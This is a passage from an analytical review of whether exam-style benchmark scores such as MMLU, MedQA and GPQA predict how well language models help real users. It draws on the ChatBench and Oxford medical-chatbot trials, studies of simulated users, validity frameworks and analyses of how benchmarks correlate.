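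People also corrected the models. On questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time, some users still reached the right answer. In nearly half of these cases the model had given it to them, so their way of asking had helped. In others, the user overruled the model, which happened more with Llama because it made more mistakes. Vague messages therefore lowered the stronger model's results, and users' own knowledge raised Llama's. On moral scenarios, for example, Llama scored 49% alone, but its users scored 72%, not significantly below the 79% that people scored without help.

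Most people gained from the chatbot. Those who tried each question before the chat then corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalyzed these data with a statistical model that separates question difficulty from a person's ability. They estimate that Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 points and GPT-4o by 24. They also estimate each person's ability to work alone and with a model. The correlation between the two was at most 0.64, so the people who did best alone were not always the best with a chatbot. People who were better at judging what the model knew benefited more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone, and testing a model by itself cannot capture that difference between users.

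Their further claim, that people and GPT-4o together beat GPT-4o alone, depends on how the model is tested alone. They put solo accuracy at 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, which matches the letter-only scores. Weighting each subject in ChatBench by its number of questions gives free-text averages of about 87% for GPT-4o and 64% for Llama, compared with 78% and 69% for people who went straight to the chatbot. By this measure, people improved on Llama's answers but did worse with GPT-4o than if they had simply pasted in the question.

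### The Oxford trial

A randomized trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), tested something closer to ordinary use. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including gallstones, a common cold, bleeding around the brain and kidney stone pain. Each described the patient's symptoms, life and medical history, and included some irrelevant details.

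The 1,298 participants, all living in the UK, imagined being the patient. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The study randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before replying) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a site they trusted, often the National Health Service's.

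The three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant who named at least one condition on the list got credit. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
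| Model mentions one in the chat with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a rate of roughly 45%. It was also better at naming the most serious possibilities. The groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care. Most people in every group chose wrongly, usually by underestimating the urgency.

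This looks much worse for chatbots than the ChatBench results, but the Oxford control group could use the internet, while people working alone in ChatBench had no outside help. A chatbot can therefore improve on a person's unaided guess and still be no better than the health service's website.

### Where the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when given the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. One reason is that users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

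The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then Australia's emergency line. In two conversations, the model's first suggestion was right, but the model added wrong ones when the user gave more details.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar terms, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one of them to lie down in a dark room. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes the other as writing "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model sent that person to the emergency room. The first user didn't mention a sudden onset, which is medically relevant, so the model had some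 reason to treat the two differently. But the symptoms they both described are alarming even without it, and a doctor would have asked how the pain began.

An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Let m be the share of conversations in which it did so, a the share of those in which the user then named one, and b the share of the other conversations in which the user named one anyway. The users' score is

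m × a + (1 − m) × b.

For GPT-4o, m is 0.657 and the score is at most 0.345. Even if b were zero, a could be at most 0.345/0.657, or about 53%. So when any of the three models mentioned a relevant condition, its users failed to pass one on roughly half the time or more.

The models suggested about two conditions in a typical conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions that users named at the end, 38.7% were right, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Some users wrote that they had trusted the model because it seemed confident. But one user with the kidney stone scenario noticed Llama 3's mistake about the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

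The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models' scores and their users' scores. One correct condition was enough for credit, so longer lists were more likely to earn it, and users named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model given the whole scenario and asked for all relevant conditions is likely to name more. The scoring doesn't explain why the control group did better than the users, since the same rule applied to both groups.

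### The comparison with MedQA

To see whether an exam could have predicted these results, Bean and colleagues picked out 236 MedQA questions that mention conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. They scored each model on the questions for each scenario and compared that score with how the model's users did, which gave 30 comparisons. In all 30, the exam score was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition, and in 26 it was higher than the share who chose the right level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. A model's exam score for a scenario was largely unrelated to how well its users did on that scenario.

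The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gaps, because some of the exam scores are based on very few questions. There were six on tinnitus, ten on bleeding around the brain and 40 each on pneumonia and anemia. A model that would get 80% right in the long run has a standard error of about 13 points on ten questions, which is enough random error to hide a moderate relationship. Also, a question that mentions gallstones may ask about something no patient needs to know, such as how a drug works.

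The comparison is also between scenarios rather than models. Someone choosing a chatbot wants to know whether one with a higher MedQA score will serve its users better. The trial could not answer that because it tested three models whose users all did about equally badly.

In MedQA's defense, nobody designed it to measure how well a model works with a patient, and its scores had correctly indicated that the models in the trial had the medical knowledge. The doctors wrote new scenarios, so the models could not have memorized them, and the models still named a relevant condition almost every time. But even with all the facts, they chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average, and a patient deciding whether to call an ambulance needs that judgment more than the name of a disease.

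The trial shows that exam scores can't be used to predict what patients will get from a chatbot. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, compares chatbots to new medications and wants developers to test them with diverse, real users before release.

### Can a simulated user replace a real one?

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a second model play the user, as in the conversational tests of the previous section. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, using GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge who consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario.

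The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the real users on both. Their results also varied far less than real users' did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their results also didn't show which scenarios real users would find hard. In scenarios where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the level of care, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores, although ten scenarios per model leave wide margins of error.

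ChatBench allows a more precise comparison because it has many more questions. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in two ways. In one, it received only the MMLU question and instructions to act like a person. In the other, they first fine-tuned it on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. The table shows how well several methods predicted users' accuracy on questions outside that set.

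| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o's users | Correlation, Llama's users |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, fine-tuned on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The ordinary simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than asking the model the question directly, mainly because it didn't make human mistakes and so predicted perfect scores far too often. Fine-tuning the simulator helped, but for Llama its predictions were only slightly better than those from the free-text score. Fine-tuning also requires thousands of real conversations, and a simulator fitted to MMLU questions might not work for patients.

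Two studies of customer service tasks, in which a model helps a user do something like return a purchase, found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong and often rated the service more generously.

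Simulated users can also make a model look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates with simulated users were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on hard ones. The rates also changed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English, so a developer who relied on it could miss problems that mainly affect those speakers.

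### Real patients and motivated users

The Oxford participants earned £2.25 for acting out illnesses. A person with real pain has more reason to describe it fully and read the reply carefully, but they may also be frightened, and they lack the written summary of symptoms that participants had. It is unclear whether the added motivation outweighs these disadvantages. The control group was acting too, so low effort alone would not make the chatbot users do worse than the control group, unless a conversation takes more effort than a search.

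An earlier trial suggests that the right tool can help people in this position. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople how urgently a described patient needed care, before and after using either a language model or a symptom checker, an app that takes users through questions about symptoms in a set order. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a good symptom checker and did not change with the language model. The app may have helped because users did not need to know which facts mattered.

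*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a chatbot that asked specific clarifying questions at the start of 96% of its conversations, which an ordinary chatbot rarely did. People who brought their own health questions preferred the chatbot that asked for clarification. Its questions can help bring out facts that users would otherwise omit, but the preference does not show that users made better decisions.

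Evidence from people with real symptoms is scarce. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* covered four studies of how well language models judge urgency, and patients didn't enter their own symptoms in any of them. In a more recent study, Google's chatbot took the medical histories of 98 real patients at one hospital. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). This is encouraging about safety under supervision, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off than they would have been with a form or a nurse.

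### Newer models and other tasks

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they used are now far behind the best. They expect newer models to score higher on medical exams but think it is unclear whether users would benefit. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, went further when the results came out, saying that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician." The trial supports her claim for the models it tested, but it can't show whether the claim holds for models released more than a year later.

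Newer models could reduce some of the losses. Follow-up questions from the model, such as how a headache began, would recover facts that users omit, and a single clear recommendation would leave users less to sort out. More medical knowledge alone would help little, since the old models already identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the facts.

A larger trial in China should provide better evidence. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), it was designed to have 6,360 laypeople each diagnose one of 48 short cases before and after using either DeepSeek's models or a search engine. The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry, last updated that November, contains no results.

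People with more training have gained a lot from models. In the randomized trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students who did not. In a case of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The trial had only 68 students, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Medical students know which findings matter and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, both of which the Oxford participants had trouble with.

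Training does not protect people from a model's mistakes, however. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions with a model's help. They became more accurate overall but sometimes followed the model when it was wrong. Riedl and Weidmann found the same problem in older data on people who received a model's advice but could not discuss it. On every question the model got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The benefit of a model with 90% accuracy therefore depends partly on whether its users can recognize its wrong answers.

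In the broadest comparison of models, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic office tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a contract. Some worked alone and others had one of 13 models. Experts graded the results from 0 to 7, and the average was 3.3 without a model and 3.9 with one. People with a model also worked faster. The benefit was clear for analysis and writing but small and uncertain for tasks that required other software, possibly because the participants had only a basic chat window.

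The 13 models differed widely in age and in the computing power used to train them. For each year of model progress, people finished about 8% faster. The quality of their work did not improve, even though the models' unaided work kept getting better. Merali concludes that users settle for a certain standard and limit what they get out of a stronger model. The bonus may have contributed, since it paid nothing extra above a grade of 5. But the average grade was well below that, so most people still had a reason to do better.

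Merali did not compare the results with exam scores. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that computing power closely predicts MMLU accuracy once models have had the same preparation. Ranking these models by exam score would therefore probably have predicted who finished sooner, but not whose work was better.

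## What do exam-style scores measure, and how well?

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Testers can't observe a model's knowledge directly either, so they have to infer it from the model's answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for validity, and the table applies four of them to MMLU.

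| Kind of validity | What it requires | For MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Content | the questions cover every important part of the ability | 57 subjects, but the law questions assume US law and no question asks for a piece of writing |
| Convergent | scores agree with other tests of the same ability | models that do well should also do well on other knowledge tests |
| Discriminant | scores agree less with tests of other abilities | the ranking should differ somewhat from that of a reasoning test |
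| Predictive | scores forecast results outside the test | models that do well should give users more correct answers |

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the conclusion that someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. They write the reasoning as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

meaning that the measured scores M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. Suppose the inference is only that a model would do equally well on more questions of the same kind. It then has to be true that the model never trained on the test questions, that they are a random sample of their kind, and that there are enough of them. MMLU has plenty of questions, but many have leaked, and free practice exams from the web are not a random sample of anything.

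In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no fixed test can show general ability. They compare such tests to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the world. Grover walks through a room of carrots and a room of things that can tickle you, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. They object to calling such tests "general", but a finite set of questions can still be useful for measuring something narrower.

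### Why an exam can work for students and fail for models

A medical licensing exam leaves out most of what a doctor does, but a pass is good evidence about a medical student because examiners can assume that every candidate has the untested skills. Students can hold a conversation, notice that someone is frightened and remember what a patient told them a minute ago, and they have spent years on hospital wards under supervision. They differ mainly in medical knowledge, so the exam has to measure that. A model may know more medicine than any of them and still lack a basic skill that no examiner thought to check. In the Oxford trial, the models knew the relevant conditions but often failed to get the facts from the user.

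Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make this argument more formally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. People misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. A keystone is a set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. Keystones are a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Otherwise, a model can pass and still misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would.

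To look for such cases, the researchers had seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But models that had defined a concept correctly failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and just as often when asked to edit one. When they only had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

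The argument assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. That is reasonable for a rhyme scheme, but many economics students can define a Nash equilibrium but not find one. The models tested are also old. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a high-scoring model has the skills that a high-scoring person usually has.

### How benchmark makers justify their tests

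Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each benchmark was built and justified.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence or arguments for its validity | 53.4% |
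| Reused data from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Used human exams or other existing material | 38.2% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

(In its recommendations, the paper gives 38.2% for reuse of benchmarks and exams together, which doesn't fit its own results.)

Nearly half the definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness, and under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Reusing exam questions can also cause problems that are easy to miss. For example, when an exam bans calculators, its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle awkward ones.

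Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they want to measure, keep other skills such as output formatting from affecting the score, and choose questions that represent the whole task. If they reuse data, they should report its weaknesses. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, study the mistakes that models make, and explain why the test is valid. As an example, the researchers assess GSM8K and find it a generally valid test of school math problems, but they want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

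The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also measures what papers report, which can differ from how good the tests are. A benchmark can be sound even if its makers never calculated a margin of error, and its users can calculate one later.

### Wrong answers in the key

Mistakes in the test itself are easier to count. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some questions are unclear, such as one that refers to "equation 16" without printing it. Others have several correct options or none, and some have the wrong option marked as correct. Virology had the highest error rate, at 57% of the questions checked.

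Such errors hardly matter for a model that scores 50%, but they matter a lot near the top. Let e be the share of faulty questions, a the model's accuracy on sound questions, and g how often it agrees with the key on faulty ones. Its score is

S = (1 − e)a + eg.

With e at 6.49% and g at 25%, a model that answered every sound question correctly would score 95.1%. If two models score 90% and 92%, the weaker one appears to make 25% more mistakes. But by the formula, their error rates on sound questions are 5.5% and 3.3%, so the weaker model makes about 64% more mistakes on those questions.

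Memorization makes this worse, because a model that has memorized the answer key also repeats the key's errors. If two models were equally good on the sound questions, but one agreed with the key on 75% of the faulty questions and the other on 25%, the first would score 3.2 points higher for giving wrong answers. Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, and they suggest memorization as a possible reason. A simpler explanation in law is that some questions count as faulty because they don't say that US law applies, and a model that assumes it does will still get them right.

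The reported rankings also change a lot once the faulty questions are removed. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to joint first. But only 43 sound virology questions remained, and first place had just one more correct answer than fifth, 40 to 39. On human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%, too large a drop to be explained by removing faulty questions. It may have refused many questions, or the scoring program may have misread its answers. The estimate of how many questions are faulty is more reliable than these changes in rank.

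### Scores on different tests mostly agree

Models mostly rank similarly on tests with different questions and formats, which suggests that exam scores don't mainly reflect leaks and tricks. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

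This suggests a common factor, an underlying ability that helps with all the tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for one using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation among models. That sum captured about half of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a four-option exam, had the largest weight, just ahead of a coding test and a set of competition math problems. It therefore tracks the common factor about as well as any other single test in the collection.

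A second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating software and weaker at vision and advanced math, and the top five were all versions of Claude. In other research described by the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) and another found only one.

The common factor has two possible explanations, which the Epoch analysis calls "deep" and "contingent". The deep explanation is that one ability underlies all these tasks. The contingent explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers improve them together because customers want them all. Today's scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters for a task that no developer has worked on, because a high GPQA score would predict success at it only if the deep explanation is right.

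The correlations also depend on which models are compared. Suppose that a score is the sum of a shared ability, which varies among the models with standard deviation σ, and a part specific to the test, with standard deviation s. The correlation between two such tests is

σ²/(σ² + s²).

If σ, the spread in the models' shared ability, is 10 points and s is 5, the correlation is 0.80. Among rivals with a σ of only 3 points, the correlation on the same tests falls to 0.26. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks are therefore higher when the models span many years, because a 2019 model scores lower than a 2025 model on almost any benchmark.

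Tests can also agree for reasons other than the ability they are meant to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and left out eight that were saturated or had formatting problems. Tests of knowledge agreed with tests of reasoning about as well as they agreed with one another, so MMLU passes the convergent check but does poorly on the discriminant one. The pattern held separately for models from before and after October 2024. One test labeled as a measure of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. In one of its questions, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The correct option is that nobody can tell, which a careful reader will choose whether biased or not.

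Test format also mattered. A multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like refusal tests with written answers. In a joint analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Some of the agreement among exams may therefore come from skill at choosing between lettered options, which developers can train separately. But format can't explain why GPQA Diamond, which is also multiple-choice, agrees with the coding and software tasks in the Epoch collection.

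### Exam questions chosen to resemble user requests

Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) designed *MixEval* to make exam questions predict what users prefer. They used language models to find 2 million user queries in a crawl of the web, then compared embeddings to match queries with the most similar questions from existing benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and HellaSwag. This filtered out most questions unlike those people ask. The final test has 4,000 questions with fixed answers, and a harder version has 1,000.

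The main test's ranking of models correlated at 0.93 with their ranking by user votes on Chatbot Arena, and the harder version's ranking correlated at 0.96. Most single benchmarks did worse. Ten of 13 general benchmarks had a correlation above 0.5, but only one of eight specialized benchmarks did. Running the new test took about 6% of the time and cost of MMLU.

This is probably the best evidence that exam questions can provide some information about ordinary use. Much of the mismatch between exams and users seems to come from the choice of questions, which is fairly easy to change. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) extends this idea by learning a weight for each question from a ranking of models by preference.

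The result has limits. Arena votes show which answer a visitor liked, and companies have tuned models to win them. Arena's visitors also ask more technical questions than web users in general. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their wide range in quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. *MixEval* can draw new selections of questions, but they still come from old public tests, so this gives little protection against leaks. Exams also have no close match for some requests, such as shortening an email.

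### When rankings hold and scores do not

The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* recounts a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues made new test images for ImageNet, the image recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt describes an even harder test called ImageNot, which consists of noisy images from the web and matches ImageNet only in size. When its makers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that benchmarks reliably produce rankings, not accuracy figures.

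In those experiments, all the models learned from the same training images and did a single task. But developers prepare language models for tests to different degrees, and leaderboards combine many tasks into one ranking.

When a leaderboard combines tests by adding up each model's ranks, new entrants can reverse the order of two models whose own scores haven't changed, a problem known from voting theory. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and loses on a third. A's ranks add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B's to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A leads with the lower total. Then two weaker models join, placing last on the first two tests but between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B now leads. Averaging accuracy instead of ranks avoids this, but then the tests with the widest spread of scores affect the ranking most.

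Unequal preparation is easier to fix. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's practice questions. The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the share of variation explained by one common factor rose from 70% to 86%. Wang and Heckel used their short course of reinforcement learning, which needs no practice set with answers, to bring the rankings on two math tests into agreement.

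Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from unequal preparation, and Hardt's argument holds for language models once that is corrected. But the models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and the common factor closely followed the computing power used to train them. The study shows that different benchmarks can consistently rank bigger, better-trained models higher. It is less informative about the leading commercial models, which differ less from one another and usually can't be fine-tuned in this way by outsiders.

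### A result that could not have leaked

Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month. The proof can't have been in the training data, because nobody had found one before, though the data may have contained useful earlier work.

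This rules out the view that high scores come only from memory, at least for the strongest models. It is much weaker evidence about any particular exam score. An exam measures how often a model is right on a fixed set of questions, whereas a discovery counts as a success even if the model failed to solve many other problems. The model was also not available to the public. A model capable of new mathematics may still have memorized some of GPQA, so the proof can't be used to estimate how inflated its score is.

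### What the scores are good enough for

Exam scores are most useful for ruling out weak models. Leaks, shortcuts and extra preparation mostly push scores up, so a model that still gets only 40% on MMLU is almost certainly weak in the subjects it covers. The main exceptions are low scores caused by refusals or scoring faults, which a tester can find by reading some of the answers.

For tracking progress, a single exam works until the best models approach its ceiling. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this by assuming that a question separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. As models improve, more of the questions become too easy, and only a few hard ones still carry information. The Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI gets around this by linking many tests on one scale. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve of the form

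expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and k the steepness of the curve. Old and new models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points went roughly with a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete in tests by the evaluator METR. The index therefore tracks something beyond exams, though any two measures that rise every year will appear related. It also inherits the inflation in its benchmarks. If developers prepare harder for tests each year, part of the rise is preparation.

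Exams are much worse at distinguishing models with similar scores. Suppose one model answers 190 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly and another answers 187, or 96.0% against 94.4%. If there are nine questions that only one of them gets right, the first model got six of those and the second got three. Two equally good models would split nine questions at least that unevenly about half the time. Chance matters less on a longer test, but unequal preparation and errors in the answer key remain, and either can shift a score by several points. Removing the answer options can also change the order of models with similar scores.

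Exam scores can show whether a model suits a particular use only if someone has tested their predictive validity by comparing them with results in that use. In the Oxford trial, exam scores did not predict how well people did with a chatbot's help. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters would learn more from having doctors grade 50 of the model's drafts than from the model's MedQA score, because MedQA doesn't test letter writing.
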